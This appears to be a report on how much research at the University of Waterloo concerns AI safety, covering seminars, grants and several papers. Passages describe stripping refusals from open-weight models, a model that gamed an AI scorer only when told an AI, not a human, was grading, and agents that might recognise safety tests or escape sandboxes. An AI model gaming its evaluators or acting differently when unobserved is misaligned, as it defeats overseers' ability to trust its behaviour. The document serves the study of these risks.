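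To solve this, they design the model and the advice together. They look for a model that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed its advice, and prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model if people's responses are weak enough. In their tests on credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model. But the lender now needs to know both how savings and salary are related and what causes repayment, which makes the first objection harder to answer.

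Karimi wrote the two 2020 papers while at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, so the original idea did not come from the University of Waterloo or Waterloo.AI. The 2026 paper is Waterloo work in class (b). Li and colleagues thank Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and the O'Donovan family for support.

### What "safe" means in Rambhatla's research

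Rambhatla leads the Critical Machine Learning Lab and is affiliated with the institute, according to the University of Waterloo's *Sirisha Rambhatla*. The lab works on reliable models for transplants, surgery, aviation and climate change. In the University of Waterloo's *Research lab builds safer AI for real-world needs* (2026), Rambhatla presents AI as a support for human decisions, such as when predicting flight delays or assessing organ transplants. The same day, the institute pointed readers to an article on the lab under the headline *Working with industry to build trustworthy AI for real-world impact*. "Safer" and "trustworthy" seem interchangeable here, and both mean roughly that people can depend on the model.

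*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Rambhatla co-wrote with researchers from several universities and FAR.AI, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, uses "safe" in a narrower sense. It concerns open-weight language models, whose developers let anyone download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In this paper, a model is safe if it still refuses harmful requests after someone has modified it. A company might accidentally weaken the refusals while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, or an attacker might remove them deliberately.

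Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. For each combination of model and tampering method, software ran 40 trials with different settings. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

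The main comparison included only modified models that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but lack the ability to help anyone do harm.

All 21 models, including the five with added defences, failed against at least one kind of tampering, and each one's worst harmfulness score was above 0.74. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore can't rely on refusals alone to prevent misuse. The grader is an imperfect measure, since its scores had moderate to fairly strong correlations (0.54 to 0.71) with those of three other safety tests. The 21 models were also small, with up to 8 billion parameters, though Hossain and colleagues ran further tests on models with 32 and 70 billion.

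Passing this test would be weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a hospital. A model could refuse every harmful request and still misjudge a transplant patient. The test also may not apply to an accurate transplant model, which may have no refusals to remove.

### Trust, fairness and the computer science group

Creager, another affiliate in engineering, shares the institute's facial recognition project with Lai-Tze Fan. Creager also directs the Socially Embedded Machine Intelligence Lab, which aims to build reliable and equitable systems that promote what *Elliot Creager* calls "user data autonomy". The phrase presumably means that people should have more control over what happens to their data.

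The AI group in Waterloo's computer science school set out a wider agenda in its "AI and Society" statement on the University of Waterloo website. The statement calls for AI systems that are safe, fair, interpretable, ethical and trustworthy, and describes research under each heading. It is undated, but it proposes a workshop for April 2019 and mentions teaching in winter 2020, so the group probably wrote and revised it around then.

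Under "safe", Ben-David was developing algorithms that "raise a flag" when a case falls outside the range where they can be confident. A self-driving car with such an algorithm might then slow down or hand over control. Ben-David was also studying how to define fairness and how much achieving it reduces a system's usefulness. Under "interpretable", Edith Law had people discuss ambiguous text, then used their disagreements to find features that would make a classifier easier to understand.

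The group listed nine courses on AI and society, four of them taught by Robin Cohen. It set its own agenda, but suggested that the institute host international research platforms and help pay for their technical staff. One such platform would be a virtual laboratory where health researchers could recruit thousands of remote participants.

Cohen's research is largely about trust between agents, which may be people or programs. One example is deciding which sellers in an online marketplace to believe when some may be colluding. Cohen has applied similar methods to misinformation on social media and health discussion boards, and has worked with Hoey on building human-like moral decision-making into a neural network.

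Cohen also takes part in a multi-university training program in responsible AI, described on Toronto Metropolitan University's website. The program's *Our Research* page lists three themes: AI ethics by design, AI accountability, and privacy-enhanced analytics. Cohen is listed as a key researcher in the first two. Maura Grossman, who studies how machine learning can find evidence for legal cases, is listed under the same two themes. Waterloo.AI does not run the program, so Cohen's part in it is at most the work of an affiliate, not the institute's own.

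### Google's chair in the future of work

The training program promises an approach free of "undue sector influence", which is harder to promise when a technology company funds research on its own field, as Google does at Waterloo. Law became the first Google Chair in the Future of Work and Learning on October 1, 2025, under a $1 million research agreement, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Edith Law named inaugural Google Chair in the Future of Work* (2025). Law is also executive director of the Future of Work Institute, which received a separate $450,000 from the university's Global Futures Fund. The chair and the institute are both class (c), whether or not Waterloo.AI affiliates take part.

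Besides providing money, Google sent researchers to campus for three days in September 2025 to ask students, faculty and staff how AI was affecting their studies and work, the University of Waterloo reported. Google mentors then joined a workshop where students built prototypes with AI tools. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, said she looked forward to creating "AI-powered learning prototypes alongside students".

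There are good reasons to accept such an arrangement. Law gains money and contact with people who build widely used products, and may be able to influence those products before they reach a classroom. The workshop also asked students to think critically about AI's role in education, and the university's grant gives the Future of Work Institute some support from outside Google.

But Google has a commercial interest in schools and employers adopting AI, and funding can affect which questions researchers ask even if nobody interferes with the answers. Law described the task as designing learning tools that take "full advantage of AI's potential while being cognizant of its risks". That leaves less room for the possibility that some classes would be better off without the tools. The announcement does not mention who decides what the chair studies or whether Google can review results before publication.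 Those terms would be better evidence of independence than the chair's general aims, and so would a published study finding that a Google product didn't help students.

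## How much of this concerns the safety or governance of advanced AI?

Little of what Waterloo.AI itself runs or funds concerns the safety or governance of advanced AI. Of the 71 events listed in its seminar series, one has a title about aligning language models and one about AI accountability. Two of its seven seed-fund projects study ethics, but neither deals with loss of control. Waterloo professors do more of this work with outside funding, including a proposal for "wise" AI and research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, though some of these professors have no obvious tie to the institute.

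### The seminar series

The institute chooses and hosts its own seminars, so they are a reasonable guide to its interests. It listed 71 talks, webinars and panels from September 2018 to March 2025, with no entries for spring 2022. The table classifies them by title and counts each one once.

| Subject of the title | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of language models | 1 | Amrit Singh Bedi, December 2024 |
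| Governance and accountability | 1 | Sarah Cen, April 2024 |
| Ethics of autonomous agents | 1 | Houssam Abbas, October 2022 |
| Safety of robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 4 | Saber Jafarpour on safety assurance; Radoslav Ivanov on safe autonomy |
| Fairness and privacy | 4 | Han Zhao on fair prediction; Franziska Boenisch on privacy and memorization |
| Trust, reliability and interpretability in general | 9 | Amir-Hossein Karimi on trustworthy collaboration; Thomas Dietterich on performance guarantees |
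| Everything else | 51 | Board games, biodiversity, medical images, inventory management |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. For example, Elliot Creager's talk on building AI "that works for everyone" is listed under fairness, though it may have been mostly about data.

Bedi's subject was inference-time alignment, which steers a language model's answers as it produces them, without retraining it. One common method is to have a second model score several possible continuations and keep the best. This can make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests or simply make it more polite, and it's unclear from the title which Bedi had in mind. A speaker whose talk had a purely technical title may also have spent half an hour on risks.

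The first five rows include 11 of the series' 35 events from September 2022 onward and none of its 36 earlier events. But most of the growth was in talks on robots, fairness and privacy.

The institute advertised at least five more seminars between April and September 2025. Their subjects were robustness and privacy, watermarks that protect datasets and models, incentives for sharing the work of training a model, the history of databases, and how AI search tools credit their sources. The seminar on AI search could count as governance, though more of the web economy than of advanced AI.

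The institute may also have views that its choice of speakers doesn't reflect. A search found no institute position on the most capable AI models, catastrophic risk or AI legislation, though one may exist. It would not be very surprising if the institute had stayed out of these debates, since its roughly 300 affiliates probably disagree about them.

### Two networks funded as AI safety

Three Waterloo computer scientists belong to research networks funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* (2025). Each network receives $700,000 over two years through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, which the federal government launched in 2024.

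Maura Grossman co-directs the first with Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, and Yuntian Deng is a member. The team studies AI-generated material in courts. Forging a photograph, video or recording is now cheap, but hiring an expert to examine one is too expensive for most cases. Lawyers and people representing themselves also file documents with invented citations, and Grossman counted more than 500 cases involving fictitious opinions or other misrepresentations. The team plans a free, open-source tool to help courts identify AI-generated content.

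Such a tool would have to be very accurate. Suppose a court system checks 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them forged, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of both genuine and forged exhibits. It would catch 19 forgeries but also flag 49 genuine exhibits, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A judge who trusted it too much could throw out a parent's genuine recording in a custody case.

Wenhu Chen belongs to the second network, which studies Nigerian Pidgin English, a language spoken by more than 140 million people in West Africa. Language models sometimes misclassify non-standard English as toxic, so platforms that rely on them may censor harmless posts. Chen and colleagues are building bias and safety tests for Nigerian Pidgin, along with tools for auditing models and reducing the problem. A network of citizens in Nigeria will evaluate the datasets and models.

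Forging evidence is a misuse of general-purpose AI, so the courts project partly fits the definition of advanced AI safety used here. The dialect project is closer to responsible AI. Neither is about a system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, although a program with "AI Safety" in its name funds them. Deng's share falls under class (b), work by an affiliate, but the university's announcement does not mention Waterloo.AI.

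### The proposal for "wise" AI

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) addresses misaligned goals directly. It argues that AI systems are clever but lack wisdom, and that this makes them less safe. Waterloo psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann led the group, and the co-authors include Waterloo computer scientist Kate Larson and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

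They define wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that no calculation can settle, perhaps because values conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some strategies deal with the problem itself, such as the rule of thumb "avoid the worst case". Others manage those strategies through metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. For example, a heart specialist might have two sensible rules, to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more. When a junior colleague knows the patient better, she has to notice what she doesn't know, decide which rule applies, and check that the result makes sense.

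The safety argument begins with ordinary failures, such as a bad surgical robot or incompetent tax advice. A system that accurately judged its own confidence could recognize a risky moment and ask for help. To build this, developers could make a model pause whenever its confidence drops below a set threshold, then try again or consult an outside source. They could also train a separate "auditor" to look for contradictions in the model's reasoning.

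Johnson and colleagues then discuss the fear that a very powerful AI might pursue a badly specified goal and resist correction. They think alignment alone may not solve this, because people disagree about values and today's values may be wrong. Training AI to follow current values could also slow moral progress. They would rather align AI to good ways of reasoning. For example, a system might lean toward doing nothing when an action would be harmful under any of several competing norms. They also want institutions to channel the behaviour of AI agents, as governments and markets try to do with people.

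The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. An attempt to build wise AI might fail or produce a kind of wisdom that is bad for humans, and someone might use a wise system maliciously. The paper's main reply is that the attempt would be riskier than stopping all AI progress, but clearly better than racing ahead without trying to make AI wise. It also points out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good.

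That last point is the weakest part of the case. People who reflect well on their own thinking usually also have human emotions, upbringings and reputations to protect. A machine could have excellent self-knowledge and a bad goal, and the self-knowledge would help it pursue that goal with fewer mistakes. Deciding which reasoning strategies are "good" also reintroduces value judgments. Even a bias toward inaction isn't neutral, because it favours whoever benefits from things staying as they are.

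Testing would be difficult too. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems new versions of the dilemmas psychologists use with people, and having raters score the reasoning. But they acknowledge that raters may like an answer for the wrong reasons, and that AI systems sometimes invent explanations for what they did. A system could therefore learn to sound humble without being more cautious. The evidence that models are poor at metacognition comes mostly from studies published in 2024, so it may not hold for current models.

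### Larson and the risks of many agents

Larson's other research comes closer than anything else here to the safety of advanced AI. Larson co-led the institute's seed-fund project on radiation treatment and, according to the University of Toronto (2026), is a professor at Waterloo and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Larson co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Johnson and colleagues cite when they discuss cooperation. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI can help everyone involved reach a better outcome when they have trouble understanding, communicating with or trusting one another.

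Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, examine what happens when that fails. They describe three ways a group of agents can go wrong:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars swerve the same way to avoid a crash.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

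Agents that are each aligned with their owners can still come into conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things. Testing each model separately can also miss dangers. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful tasks, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards had been disabled. Individual models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but the success rate rose to 43% when the experimenters split the work between the two.

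In their own experiment, they trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 made-up documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 10. It never tried this when told that a human would score them. The documents had taught the model the trick, so the 4% figure doesn't show how often other models would cheat. But the result is a problem for the many safety plans that use one AI to supervise another.

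Hammond and colleagues also discuss governance, including identification for AI agents, rules on who pays when several agents cause harm together, and automatic halts like those that stop trading when share prices move too sharply.

Little of this should be credited to Waterloo. Larson is one of 44 authors and is listed among the advisers, the last group in an order based roughly on size of contribution. Hammond and colleagues also state that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the work, and Waterloo.AI had no stated part in it.

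### Protecting agents from their tools

Meng Xu and Sihang Liu, two other Waterloo computer scientists, received $254,116 to study the security of AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Meng Xu and Sihang Liu awarded $254k from National Cybersecurity Consortium* (2025). An agent usually has a language model, a memory, a way to break tasks into steps, and a set of tools. Its developer controls the first three, but other people often write the tools. A tool for reading calendars, for instance, might contain a flaw or secretly copy private messages.

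The team will collect open-source agents and test whether a user's prompts can trigger malicious behaviour in their tools. In a controlled setting, it will also try to replace genuine tools with malicious ones. The team will use the results to design sandboxes, which limit what a piece of software can reach. For example, a sandboxed calendar tool could read appointments but not access messages or the internet. The grant will also help train three graduate students.

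Hammond and colleagues distinguish security, which prevents harm to a system, from safety, which prevents harm from it. Xu and Liu's project starts with security, since a bad tool harms the agent. But the two overlap, because a hijacked agent can then harm its user or others. A good sandbox might also limit the damage from an agent with bad goals, as long as the agent can't escape. Xu and Liu are members of the university's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute, and the announcement doesn't mention Waterloo.AI, so the project is best treated as class (c).

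### Events around the institute

Waterloo.AI also had no visible role in the two 2026 events that dealt most explicitly with these subjects. The first was a one-day workshop on June 2 at Western University in London, Ontario. Western University and University of Waterloo's *Aligning AI for Safety, Sustainability, and Humanity* (2026) describes it as a joint initiative of the two universities. Its topics included robustness, interpretability and value alignment under the safety theme, as well as energy-efficient computing, fairness and governance. EasyChair's *AISSH-26* (2026) lists three organizers, Apurva Narayan, Umair Rehman and Atrisha Sarkar, all with Western email addresses. Narayan had spoken in Waterloo.AI's seminar series in December 2023, but that is a personal link rather than an institutional one. The organizers later invited presenters to submit full papers for a published volume,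 which should make it easier to judge how much of the workshop was about alignment.

The second was a public discussion of autonomous agents, "AI: Opportunity, Risk and the Choices Ahead", which the University of Waterloo advertised for October 29. Some of the speakers were to come from the Faculty of Mathematics, which had already addressed AI risk at its second Research Discovery Days, apparently in 2023. That event had the theme "Mitigating Risks of AI" and covered ethical dilemmas and security risks, according to the university's *Math event will tackle risks of AI*.

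A student at nearby Wilfrid Laurier University has also founded the Waterloo AI Association (2026), an AI safety and governance group with 22 members. The group says the region has no organized AI safety presence to reach students heading to AI companies, but it was raising money at the time and had a reason to stress this gap.

### Does fairness and security research count as safety research?

These counts depend on a narrow definition of safety, and many researchers would prefer a wider one. Hammond and colleagues call the division between safety, governance and ethics somewhat artificial. Biased or unreliable systems hurt people now, and the methods for fixing them may also work on more powerful ones. For example, a model that can estimate its own uncertainty is useful both in a hospital and in an autonomous agent. Under a wider definition, the institute's seminars on safe robots and the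 research under the O'Donovan chairs already count as safety work.

Supporters of dedicated research can reply that loss of control poses a problem the other fields rarely face: the system may react to being checked. A loan model gives the same answer whether or not an auditor is watching, but the Llama model in the film-review experiment behaved differently depending on who it was told would score it. A more capable agent might pass a safety test because it recognized the test, and research on fairness gives engineers no particular reason to look for this behavior.

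The wider view seems right about methods, but they apply less broadly than it implies. Engineers can prove that a robot arm will stay away from people because they can define "too close" as a distance, but nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a general-purpose agent might do with an internet connection.

The kitchen robots described by Stephen Smith, the institute's director, combine both kinds of problem. A proven controller could stop the arm from hitting someone, but the language model could still direct it to store drain cleaner beside the juice. Checking the arm is well within the expertise of Waterloo's roboticists, but checking the model's decisions requires research on its goals and on whether it would behave the same way unobserved.
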